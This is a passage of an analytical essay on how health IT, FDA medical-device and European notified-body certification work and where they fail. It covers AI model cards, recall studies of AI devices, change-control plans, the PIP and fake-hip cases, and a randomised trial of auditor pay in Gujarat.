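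Certification has also helped outsiders by requiring vendors to report on the usability of their products. Some vendors gave a score on the System Usability Scale, a short questionnaire about how easy a product is to use. *Evaluating Improvements and Shortcomings in Clinician Satisfaction With Electronic Health Record Usability* used these reports to compare products certified under the 2014 requirements with their successors under the 2015 requirements, starting from the 70 vendors with the most use in the incentive programme. A usability score has narrow value, since a doctor can find a program easy to use and still get no warning about a lethal dose, but without the requirement researchers would not have had these reports to compare.

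### From checking one vendor to describing AI tools

The eClinicalWorks settlement imposed closer oversight on the company than certification had. For five years, the company had to retain an independent organisation to assess its software quality controls and to report to the HHS inspector general twice a year. It also had to tell customers promptly about safety problems, keep a full list of them on its customer website and provide updated software free. Customers who wanted to leave could have the company transfer their data without penalty. These terms addressed several problems that a single test before sale cannot, but they applied to only one company, and only after the government had sued it.

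Real-world testing is a broader answer. Vendors check certified products where clinicians use them, and ONC made this a condition of keeping a certificate. Doctors in a working clinic prescribe far more than 16 drugs, so a memorised list would be of little use. But the vendor does the testing, and a vendor willing to deceive its certifier might also choose convenient clinics or report selectively.

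ONC's HTI-1 rule of December 2023 then extended the programme to predictive tools inside records software, such as an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) explains that the rule's definition covers technology that learns relationships from training data and produces outputs such as predictions or recommendations, regardless of how risky its use is. The new criterion took effect on 1 January 2025, according to ONC's timetable (2023).

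For these tools, vendors had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered, including who built and funded the tool, which patients it was for, what data it was trained on and how well it performed. Vendors also had to manage the tools' risks. The resulting "model card" described the tool but did not certify that it was good, and a sepsis alert that missed half the cases could still have a complete card. But a hospital could read the card before buying the tool and later compare the vendor's figures with its own.

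These requirements will have lasted less than two years. In December 2025 ONC proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removed only 14 criteria, revised seven and kept 39, including basic requirements for privacy, security and usability, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). But it abolished the model cards and the risk-management requirement for predictive tools. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026.

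ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medical devices, and for a federal rule against discrimination. HHS expects the whole rule to save about $108 million a year in perpetuity, which has a present value of $1.55 billion. That estimate covers much more than AI. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the vendors, was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

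Most public comments opposed removing the cards. Some pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose software and oversee its safety, and Nonalgorithmic agrees. This seems to me a strong reply to ONC's first argument, since a document can be useful to a hospital even if its doctors don't read it, as a purchase contract is. The appeal to the FDA is also weaker than it sounds, because the agency's device review does not cover many of the predictive tools in records software.

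Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. A large hospital group may get it, but a small clinic has little bargaining power. Monitoring also becomes the buyer's job. A sepsis alert can grow less accurate as patients and treatments change, even if its code stays the same, and after December no certification rule will require the vendor to check for this decline.

A Medicare pilot called WISeR gives some idea of what monitoring can find. In the pilot, companies in six states use AI to help decide in advance whether Medicare will pay for a treatment. According to Nonalgorithmic, the agency running Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months, over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The public learned of this only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for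 the records.

In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the total rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). This is not quite an error rate, because the tool may be right to pass doubtful requests to a person. A hospital or regulator can calculate such a figure only if someone records both the AI's answer and the final decision.

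## Medical device software at the US Food and Drug Administration

When ONC abolished its model cards, it pointed to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment. Under US law, a program that looks for tumours on a scan is a medical device, just like a pacemaker. By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI components, according to MedTech Dive.

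High-risk devices such as pacemakers need premarket approval. The manufacturer submits clinical trial results, and the FDA decides whether they give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Most moderate-risk devices take the 510(k) route, where the manufacturer has to show only that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate.

In a 510(k) review, FDA staff check that a new device has the same intended use as its predicate, a device already legally on the market, and then compare the technology. If the technology differs, they usually ask for performance data. The differences must not raise new questions about safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer with a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device and no predicate can use the De Novo route, and its device can then serve as a predicate for others. Of the 903 AI devices on the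 FDA's list in August 2024, 877 came through 510(k) and 22 through De Novo (Hayes, *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, 2025).

The FDA "clears" a 510(k) device and "approves" a high-risk one, and a buyer who confuses the two words will overestimate the evidence for a cleared device. If the older device it is compared with finds 80% of tumours, new software that also finds 80% can be equivalent, even if the hospital's own radiologists do better. The manufacturer also doesn't have to show that patients live longer. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of 1,357 AI devices to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Three devices had studies of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. That is very few, even though some software, such as a program that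 measures a heart chamber, may not need a trial of that kind.

A device cleared as equivalent to a predicate can also inherit the predicate's faults. In *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices Receiving 510(k) Clearance*, Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023) found that devices with more predicates were more likely to be recalled. Devices with older predicates had slightly fewer recalls, perhaps because an older device has had more time to reveal its faults. A University of Minnesota summary adds that a device was about 81% more likely to be recalled if at least three of its predicates were under recall than if none were. Manufacturers did not have to tell the FDA that a predicate was under recall.

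FDA clearance is a regulator's decision rather than a private certificate, and manufacturers may not sell a device that requires clearance until they have it. It belongs in this comparison because FDA staff do much the same work as a certifier. They judge a product before sale, mainly from evidence the vendor supplies, and buyers then rely on that judgment while the software continues to change. Manufacturers also pay for the review, and in 2023 the fee for a 510(k) was $19,870, with a discount for small firms. However, they cannot choose a more lenient regulator, whereas in Europe they choose among private certifiers.

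### Recalls of AI devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recall events. The researchers counted each pairing of a recall and a device as one event, so a fault in a component shared by five devices would count five times. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 events.

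About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This figure may overstate the early risk, because many AI devices were new and could only have had early recalls. Using a method that allows for this, Lee and colleagues estimated that 96.6% of devices were still free of recalls after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. By these estimates, about 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, 1.6% a year in the next two years and 0.9% a year in the two after that, so the risk does seem to be highest at the start.

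Recalls were also more common among devices whose FDA summaries reported no clinical validation. Their odds of ever having been recalled were 2.8 times those of other devices (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early. The analysis did not adjust for sales, so another possible explanation is that these companies sell more units and therefore have more users who might notice a fault.

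*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the 903 devices on the FDA's list in August 2024, 43 of which had been recalled. It separates devices without a clinical study from those whose documents left it unclear whether one had been done. The last column of the table gives the paper's model estimate for a typical radiology device that combines software with hardware and has no reported safety problems.

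| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated chance of a recall within a year (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2% to 12.7%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6% to 16.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6% to 19.2%) |

In the raw counts, devices with missing information had almost three times the recall rate of devices with a study. In the full model, the ratio fell to 1.39, with a 95% credible interval from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with anything from a slightly lower recall rate to one three and a half times as high. Ren and colleagues report an increased risk when its estimated probability is at least 80%, a looser threshold than most medical research uses.

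The drop from three to 1.39 has several causes. Devices that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, and the model adjusts for this difference. It also pulls uncertain estimates towards no effect, which is sensible with only 43 recalls and more than 30 variables. But the model also adjusts for problems that users and manufacturers reported after the sale. If poor testing leads to faults, and faults lead first to reports and then to recalls, this adjustment hides part of the effect of poor testing. The true ratio is therefore probably below the raw figure of three and may be above 1.39.

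The two studies started from the FDA's list only a few months apart, so they covered mostly the same devices and confirm each other less than they seem to. Their counts of recalled devices still differed, at 43 and 60, probably in part because they matched devices to recalls differently.

### Why recalls are a poor measure of the review

A recall can occur even if the FDA overlooked nothing, because the fault may have come from a later update or a bad batch of parts. The FDA also uses "recall" for corrections that leave the device in place, such as software patches, and a conscientious manufacturer may report more of these than a careless one. Lee and colleagues could not count updates that fixed a fault but were not labeled as recalls.

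Many faults never lead to a recall. A drop in a program's sensitivity, for example, is much harder to notice than a blank screen. If the program misses more tumours than its maker stated, the radiologist may miss the same tumours, and nobody will connect a diagnosis two years later with the software.

Recall rates also depend on how dangerous the devices are. Among 28,556 devices the FDA authorised between 2008 and 2017, those with premarket approval had recalls at 2.7 times the rate of 510(k) devices, and the most serious recalls at 7.3 times the rate. Pacemakers get the strictest review because they can kill people, and their faults lead to recalls for the same reason. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls of high-risk medical devices* (Craven, 2026) reports that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the last decade had serious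 recalls, with no major consistent link to the characteristics of the device or its trials.

The same caution applies to the finding that validated AI devices have fewer recalls. A company that pays for a clinical study may also employ better engineers, and the study itself may have made no difference. Some devices with no reported study may also have had one. Of the 43 recalled devices, 13 were recalled despite having a clinical study. If clinical studies accounted for the whole difference in the raw recall rates, and every device had had one, about 20 of the 43 would not have been recalled. The real reduction could be much smaller.

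Whether a study would help also depends on the fault. The most common problem among Ren's recalled devices, affecting 12 of the 43, was that people used the device in a way its maker had not expected or failed to use it as intended. A study that runs stored scans through the software would miss most of these problems, but a trial on working wards might find some.

Tinglong Dai, Lee's senior author, told MedTech Dive that companies skip clinical studies because the 510(k) route does not require them. He suggested that the FDA could revoke a clearance after five years if the device has no public clinical data or proof that it works in practice. This would be useful even if validation did not prevent recalls, because hospitals would learn how well the products work. But the risk of a recall is highest in the first year, so five years is a long time to wait.

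Recalls can also take years to resolve. Of the 182 recall events in Lee's study, 108 were still unresolved when the study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. GAO has kept the FDA's oversight of medical products on its list of high-risk government activities since 2009, in part because of staff shortages.

### What the review stops, and the private reviewers

The recall studies cover only authorised devices, so they cannot show what the FDA kept off the market. If reviewers find a gap in the evidence, they send the manufacturer a deficiency letter. The manufacturer may then supply better data, fix the product or withdraw the application, and the FDA can also refuse clearance. The agency does not normally publish deficiency letters or the files of refused devices, so outsiders cannot work out what share of defective devices the review catches. The same is true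 of voting machines.

The FDA's experience with private reviewers offers a little indirect evidence. Under a 1997 law, manufacturers of simpler devices can take a 510(k) application to an accredited company, which reviews it and sends its findings to the FDA for the final decision. High-risk and De Novo devices, permanent implants and life-supporting devices are not eligible. The scheme was meant to save the agency work, but FDA staff often found the private reviews inadequate, went back to the manufacturer and redid them. Private reviewers handled 9.3% of 510(k) applications in 2008 and 2.4% in 2020. In 2021 the FDA withdrew the accreditation of one of the ten companies for misrepresenting the identity, qualifications and signature of its final reviewer.

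So a regulator that rechecks private reviews does find bad ones. The evidence does not settle whether devices that went through private review have more recalls. Ren and colleagues recorded only whether a device was eligible for private review. Eligible devices had a recall rate of 5.5%, against 4.1% for the others, but after adjustment they appeared less likely to be recalled, with a wide interval. Eligibility is also a poor indicator of whether a device was privately reviewed. Even if private reviewers had examined 5% of the 437 eligible devices, twice their overall share in 2020, that would be about 22 devices, with only one recalled at the average rate.

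### Updating a model after clearance

A manufacturer must generally make a new submission if a change affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer first decides for itself whether a change meets this test. The rule is hard to apply to AI because retraining a model on new data can change its answers in ways that are hard to foresee, and a company that has to apply again each time may prefer to leave an outdated model in place.

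A predetermined change control plan is meant to solve this problem. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) divides the plan into three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second is a protocol for making and testing them, including the results the new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

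One of the guidance's examples is software that reads chest X-rays and moves possible cases of a misplaced feeding tube to the front of the radiologist's queue. The guidance doesn't specify figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the authorised model flags 85% of misplaced tubes and 10% of correctly placed ones. The plan allows retraining on new images if the new model flags at least 90% of misplaced tubes, with a 95% confidence interval entirely above 85%, and no more than 10% of correctly placed ones.

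The manufacturer collects new X-rays, keeps the test images separate from the training images and retrains the model. The new version flags 368 of 400 misplaced tubes, or 92%, with a confidence interval of about 89% to 94%, and passes this part of the test. If the manufacturer had used only 50 such images and the model had flagged 46, the result would also have been 92%, but with an interval of about 81% to 97%. The model would have failed, because a test that small cannot rule out that it is no better than the old version.

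The limit on false alarms matters just as much, because a model that flagged every X-ray would catch all the misplaced tubes but be useless for sorting the queue. If the new version also stays within this limit, the manufacturer updates the label, informs users as the plan requires and releases the version without a new submission.

Suppose the manufacturer retrains the model on the same images to recognise a collapsed lung, and it does this just as accurately. The manufacturer still needs a new submission to sell that function, because the plan did not include it. It also needs one if it makes a planned change but cannot follow the protocol, for instance because it has to replace the agreed method of establishing the correct answers. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can have it seized.

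*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update of this kind. Fibresolve analyses CT scans for signs of a disease that scars the lungs. Its second version adds another type of neural network and also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The researchers, including some from the company that makes Fibresolve, tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The old version detected 34 of those cases and the new one 37. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly ruled out, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%.

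These differences are too small to show that the new version is better, but the plan required only that it be "non-inferior", meaning that the data had to rule out a loss of more than 10 percentage points. Fibresolve passed easily, though the margin was generous. A fall in sensitivity from 41% to 31% would mean missing about a quarter of the patients whom the old version found.

The comparison was at least with the version that the FDA had authorised. If each update only had to come within 10 points of the previous one, performance could fall by almost 30 points over three updates. Reusing the same 300 patients also makes the comparison more precise, because both versions are tested on the same difficult cases. But developers who test many updates on the same patients may gradually fit the software to them, so a long-lived product would need new test cases from time to time.

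Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had one. The researchers could not determine why. Only 72% of the plans had public information on all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the company would notify users. A hospital may therefore know that its software can change without a new review but not know how it can change.

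### Software built on language models

As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, which produces text or images, according to MedTech Dive. It had given "breakthrough" status, which is not an authorisation, to a few such products, including tools that draft radiology reports from chest X-rays. That month, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reported a 510(k) clearance for chest X-ray software derived from a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. The software locates abnormalities such as nodules and collapsed lungs, so a tester can still compare its answers with known ones.

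A chatbot that advises on symptoms is harder to test than a database of drug codes, because a tester can draw random cases from the database but has no complete list of what patients might type. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI. According to RAPS in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), the FDA acknowledges in the paper that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual testing. The paper, which contains 26 questions, is neither draft nor final guidance, as Lenz stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026).

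One idea in the paper is to set requirements according to how much a device's output matters clinically and how autonomously the device acts. Another is a "competency assessment", which the FDA modelled loosely on how doctors are trained and examined. The device would first be tested on benchmarks and then have to demonstrate its performance in a clinical setting. The comparison with doctors is limited because examiners know from long experience what a doctor who passes an exam can usually do on a ward, but have no such experience with language models. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which would make the weaknesses of recalls and incident reports matter more.

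Many of these devices will run on a model that another company built. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that monitoring may have to cover that model too. A change control plan works best when the manufacturer decides what will change, and a firm using another company's model may not control that. The FDA has suggested a voluntary scheme in which model developers would file confidential information for its reviewers to consult. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its device is safe and effective.

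Much medical AI falls outside this system. The FDA does not currently review general chatbots, although people use them for medical advice. In 2026 the agency also relaxed its oversight of tools whose recommendations clinicians can check for themselves, as Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* explains. A pilot called TEMPO lets companies collect data from real patients without premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

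The comment period for the discussion paper closed on 19 October, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports hundreds of comments. According to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to hold developers responsible for how these devices perform. The groups argue that the companies that make the tools are best placed to evaluate them.

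## European medical device certifiers and a trial of auditor pay in India

The European Union relies on private organisations called notified bodies to decide whether riskier medical devices can be sold. It has no central agency like the FDA that reviews devices before sale. According to the House of Commons' *Regulation of medical implants*, an authority in each member state appoints and supervises the notified bodies in its country. The manufacturer chooses a notified body, in its own country or another, and pays for the assessment. A device that passes can carry the CE mark, which also appears on toasters and fireworks, as ICIJ's journalistic investigation *How Lobbying Blocked European Safety Checks For Dangerous Medical Implants* notes. The manufacturer can then sell the device throughout the EU.

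A notified body that refuses a device may lose the client's future business, including the fees for annual checks. If it passes a bad device, patients bear the harm, often years later, and they may never learn which notified body was responsible. A certifier therefore has a motive to be lenient when the client pays, the client can go elsewhere and nobody rechecks the work. (At Boeing, the manufacturer's own employees did part of the certification work, which is a closer tie than a fee.)

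The strongest evidence on this motive comes from implants and factory pollution, not software. Notified bodies also certify medical software, but software and hip implants can fail in different ways, and their examiners can make different mistakes.

### A certifier deceived

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) illegally filled breast implants with industrial-grade silicone to save money. French regulators discovered this in 2010, after tens of thousands of women had received the implants. In France alone, more than 18,600 women had them taken out.

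PIP had appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017). Such an audit can find sound procedures even if the company uses a different material from the one in its documents.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had received PIP implants in 2008, sued TÜV because PIP was insolvent. The lower German courts dismissed her claim, according to the law firm CMS. In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look through the manufacturer's business records, but had to act if there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court considered the purpose of the notified body's role to be protecting patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients could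 claim damages from a notified body (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). Patients had more success in some other courts, according to Medtech Insight's *European Court Weighs In On TÜV Rheinland PIP Case* (2017).

PIP is weak evidence that payment made TÜV lenient, although it is often the first example in arguments about captured certifiers. PIP deceived its certifier, and an auditor on a government salary who followed the same rules could have missed the silicone too. The obvious remedies are surprise visits and laboratory tests of implants taken from hospitals. A certifier that competes on price has little reason to do either unless the rules require it, so the fee may have mattered indirectly.

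ICIJ reports that some regulators had worried for years about PIP's incident reports, in which the company regularly assumed that the surgeon had torn the implant while removing it. Public authorities receive such reports, so this was partly a failure of their surveillance.

A software vendor could deceive an auditor as PIP did, by showing it one version and shipping another. The EAC guards against this in voting machines by making manufacturers deposit the certified software, which officials can compare with the version in use.

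### A certifier told of the danger

In 2012 the medical journal BMJ and The Daily Telegraph tested how notified bodies would treat a device whose dossier showed it was dangerous. They invented an all-metal hip implant, the Changi TMH, modelled on one that its maker had recalled. According to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), the dossier stated that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body. Reporters posing as a Chinese manufacturer asked 14 notified bodies in five countries for price quotes.

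Godlee, the BMJ's editor, writes in her column *Undercover action* (2012) that the investigators eventually submitted the dossier to one of the 14, EVPU in Slovakia. EVPU was happy with the design and said it would approve the hip subject to manufacturing documents and a factory visit. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* mentions a second provisional approval, from a Czech notified body whose fee depended on whether the device passed. This second approval is less certain because Godlee describes only one submission.

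No notified body issued a certificate, and a factory visit would presumably have exposed the hoax, so the test cannot show how often dangerous hips reach the market. The reporters lied about their company, but they did not hide the metal ions, and EVPU could have rejected the design on the evidence it had. Its reviewers may have wanted the business or may have been incompetent, and one dossier is not enough to tell which.

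The sales conversations give more reason to suspect that the fee influences certifiers. An official of ITC, a Czech notified body, said that ITC was on the side of manufacturers, not patients. EVPU was prepared to "cross the line" and give advice, although the rules banned notified bodies from consulting for the companies they assess. A notified body in Hungary said that its clients rarely if ever failed. The reporters also visited a firm in Seoul that called itself ITC's exclusive partner and had more than 1,000 clients. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes the firm's presentation as a sales pitch that all but guaranteed the hip access to the European market. Prices for a certificate ranged from €2,750 to €50,000.

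Salespeople may promise things that technical reviewers would later refuse. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that SGS, another of the firms, made this defence and that ITC maintained it had obeyed the law. The Hungarian Ministry of Human Resources' *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate* reports that Hungary's notified bodies knew of the risks and did not give the reporters a certificate, a contract or even an offer. Hungary had an interest in clearing its own certifiers, but the ministry's account is consistent with Godlee's.

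### Shopping for a lenient certifier

Even honest certifiers can produce a bad result if manufacturers can apply to one after another. According to IMechE, the British engineers' institution, a committee of British MPs found in 2012 that some manufacturers whose implants had failed at one notified body took them to another and obtained approval.

Suppose that each notified body has a 20% chance of wrongly certifying a particular dangerous implant, and that their decisions are independent. (Both assumptions are invented.) A manufacturer willing to try five would have a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of getting a certificate, compared with 20% if it tried only one. In practice its chance may be higher, because it can ask consultants which notified body is the most lenient and start there.

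Lenient certifiers also attract more business, so the market can become more lenient without any certifier changing its standards. Replacing a few bad certifiers would not stop this. The UK Parliament's *Tighten safety on medical implants* describes a more useful measure that the committee proposed, a public record of every time a manufacturer approaches a notified body. The next certifier could then ask why the last one had refused.

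*Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article* announced a milder step, with members of Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, agreeing to make a voluntary code of conduct mandatory. The code covers competence and assessment practices, so it might have helped with the hip, but manufacturers could still choose which notified body to pay.

### Devices approved first in Europe

If European certifiers are too lenient, the devices they approve should have more safety problems. Hwang and colleagues looked for this in a 2016 BMJ study of 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010. According to Fierce Biotech's *Devices first approved in EU more likely to encounter safety issues*, 206 of these were approved in both Europe and the United States, 63% of them in Europe first. Devices approved first in Europe had nearly three times the rate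 of safety alerts and recalls of those approved first in the United States.

The difference is large, but it is weak evidence about who should pay the certifier. 24x7's *Study US EU medical device regulation needs reform* raises the question of why a device approved first in Europe should be worse if the FDA later accepts it too. Manufacturers may launch riskier products in Europe because they need less evidence there. Hwang and colleagues also suggest that products introduced earlier in their development are more likely to cause harm, according to Medical Xpress' *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform* (2016). Either explanation could be true even if a public agency had applied Europe's rules.

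Boston Consulting Group had earlier found nearly identical recall rates in Europe and the United States. The device industry paid for that work, and the editors of several medical journals criticised it. I give more weight to the BMJ study, which was independent and peer-reviewed.

A better test would compare the notified bodies with each other. If devices approved by the cheapest and fastest bodies were recalled more often than similar devices approved by the strictest, that would be good evidence of leniency. But the data are hard to get. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union? A Systematic Review* reports that Heneghan and colleagues asked the makers of 192 withdrawn or recalled devices which body had approved each one and on what clinical data. Only four manufacturers supplied the information. More recently, *Scoping review on regulation,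 implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* also found very little evidence on European approvals because so little of the data is public.

### The 2017 reform

In 2008 the European Commission considered moving the assessment of high-risk devices from notified bodies to the European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs. ICIJ counted 200 responses to the Commission's proposals, including 117 from manufacturers, trade associations, notified bodies, consultants and experts, and 33 from healthcare workers and academics. Industry and the notified bodies firmly opposed the move, while doctors, academics and patients mostly supported it.

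By 2012 the Commission had dropped the idea of a central regulator, arguing that it would be costly and would not make Europeans safer. It cited the Boston Consulting studies without mentioning that industry had paid for them. An attempt in the European Parliament to revive a central agency failed in 2013. ICIJ attributes these decisions to lobbying, but it relies heavily on politicians who lost the argument, so its account of motives is open to dispute. The use of industry-funded studies in an official assessment is easier to establish, and it suggests that ending manufacturers' payments to certifiers would not have stopped their money from influencing the rules.

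The EU's 2017 law gave expert panels the power to double-check some of the notified bodies' decisions and required an identification number for every implant. Manufacturers continued to choose and pay the notified bodies. Glenis Willmott, who followed the law for the Parliament, had wanted to end this financial relationship but told ICIJ that doing so "was also not politically achievable".

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

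A two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat did change who paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit an annual audit from a private firm. The auditor visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases. The rules limited an auditor to three consecutive years at the same plant and allowed the regulator to decertify anyone who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements.

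The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
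- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, where auditors were not expecting it. The auditors there had put about 85% of readings within the legal limit, but the colleges found only 56%. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit and the colleges 59%. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just below it:

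| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Reported by auditors | Found on re-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Duflo and colleagues reasonably conclude that auditors were making numbers up, because so many readings fell in such a narrow band. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run cleaner that day, which might explain part of the gap but not the narrow band.

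Across all pollutants, the reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the share of readings they reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower at plants under the new system. This suggests that the improvement did not come only from more honest auditors volunteering for the new system.

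Six months after the last audits, those plants also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The drop in pollution came from the worst polluters, whom the regulator was most likely to punish by cutting off their power or water. Its size is somewhat uncertain, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

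### Why payment alone may not be enough

Every plant under the new system got randomly assigned auditors, pooled payment and re-checks together, because there were too few plants to test them separately. The results therefore don't show how much each contributed, or whether having someone other than the client pay certifiers is enough to make them tell the truth.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depended on the others. If plants could still choose their auditor, an auditor paid from the pool would still gain from a reputation for leniency. Without re-checks, a well-paid auditor could keep the fee and still invent the readings, or take a bribe. Random assignment would not help much if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

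Two findings suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy had effects of their own. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old one. Auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, where their clients still paid them. Neither comparison was randomised, so the evidence is only suggestive, but it makes it doubtful that changing the payer alone would have achieved the whole effect. Proposals to pay AI evaluators from a common pool would therefore copy only part of the reform unless they also included assigning evaluators to vendors and re-checking their results.

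The effect would probably be smaller in most software certification. Gujarat's auditors were selling reports for less than a real audit cost to carry out, so there was a lot of false reporting to remove. A laboratory that spends 18 months on a voting machine and meets the EAC every week has less opportunity to invent its results. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, while the EAC had only two accredited laboratories in 2022. Randomly assigning manufacturers to one of two laboratories would still stop them from choosing, but the EAC would have only one alternative if a laboratory did poor work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business.

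Re-checking might work even better for software with clear right answers than for waste water, which changes from day to day. A second laboratory can run the same version of a program on the same drug codes and should get the same result. If the first laboratory reported a pass and the second finds a failure, someone has to explain the difference. Re-checking would catch invented results and careless testing, but not faults that the standard doesn't cover.

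A chatbot's medical advice is harder to re-check, because two honest examiners may disagree about whether an answer was dangerous. A regulator would need to have several examiners grade the same answers independently, and measure how much their grades normally differ, before it cut anyone's pay over such a disagreement.

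## Breath-alcohol instruments and DNA software in criminal courts

In Gujarat, researchers had to hire engineers to repeat the auditors' readings, but criminal defendants have a strong motive of their own to seek a re-check. A driver accused based on a breath test, or a man whose DNA a program links to a gun, usually has a lawyer to help look for faults in the tool. What they find depends on how much of the tool the maker and the judge let them examine.

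### What approval covers

A forensic tool usually has several approvals by the time a jury hears its results. A government agency may have approved the model. For example, *Highway Safety Programs; Conforming Products List of Evidential Breath Alcohol Measurement Devices* (2017), a notice from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, lists breath testers that conform to specifications from 1993. The laboratory may also have validated the tool by running samples with known contents and checking the results against those contents.

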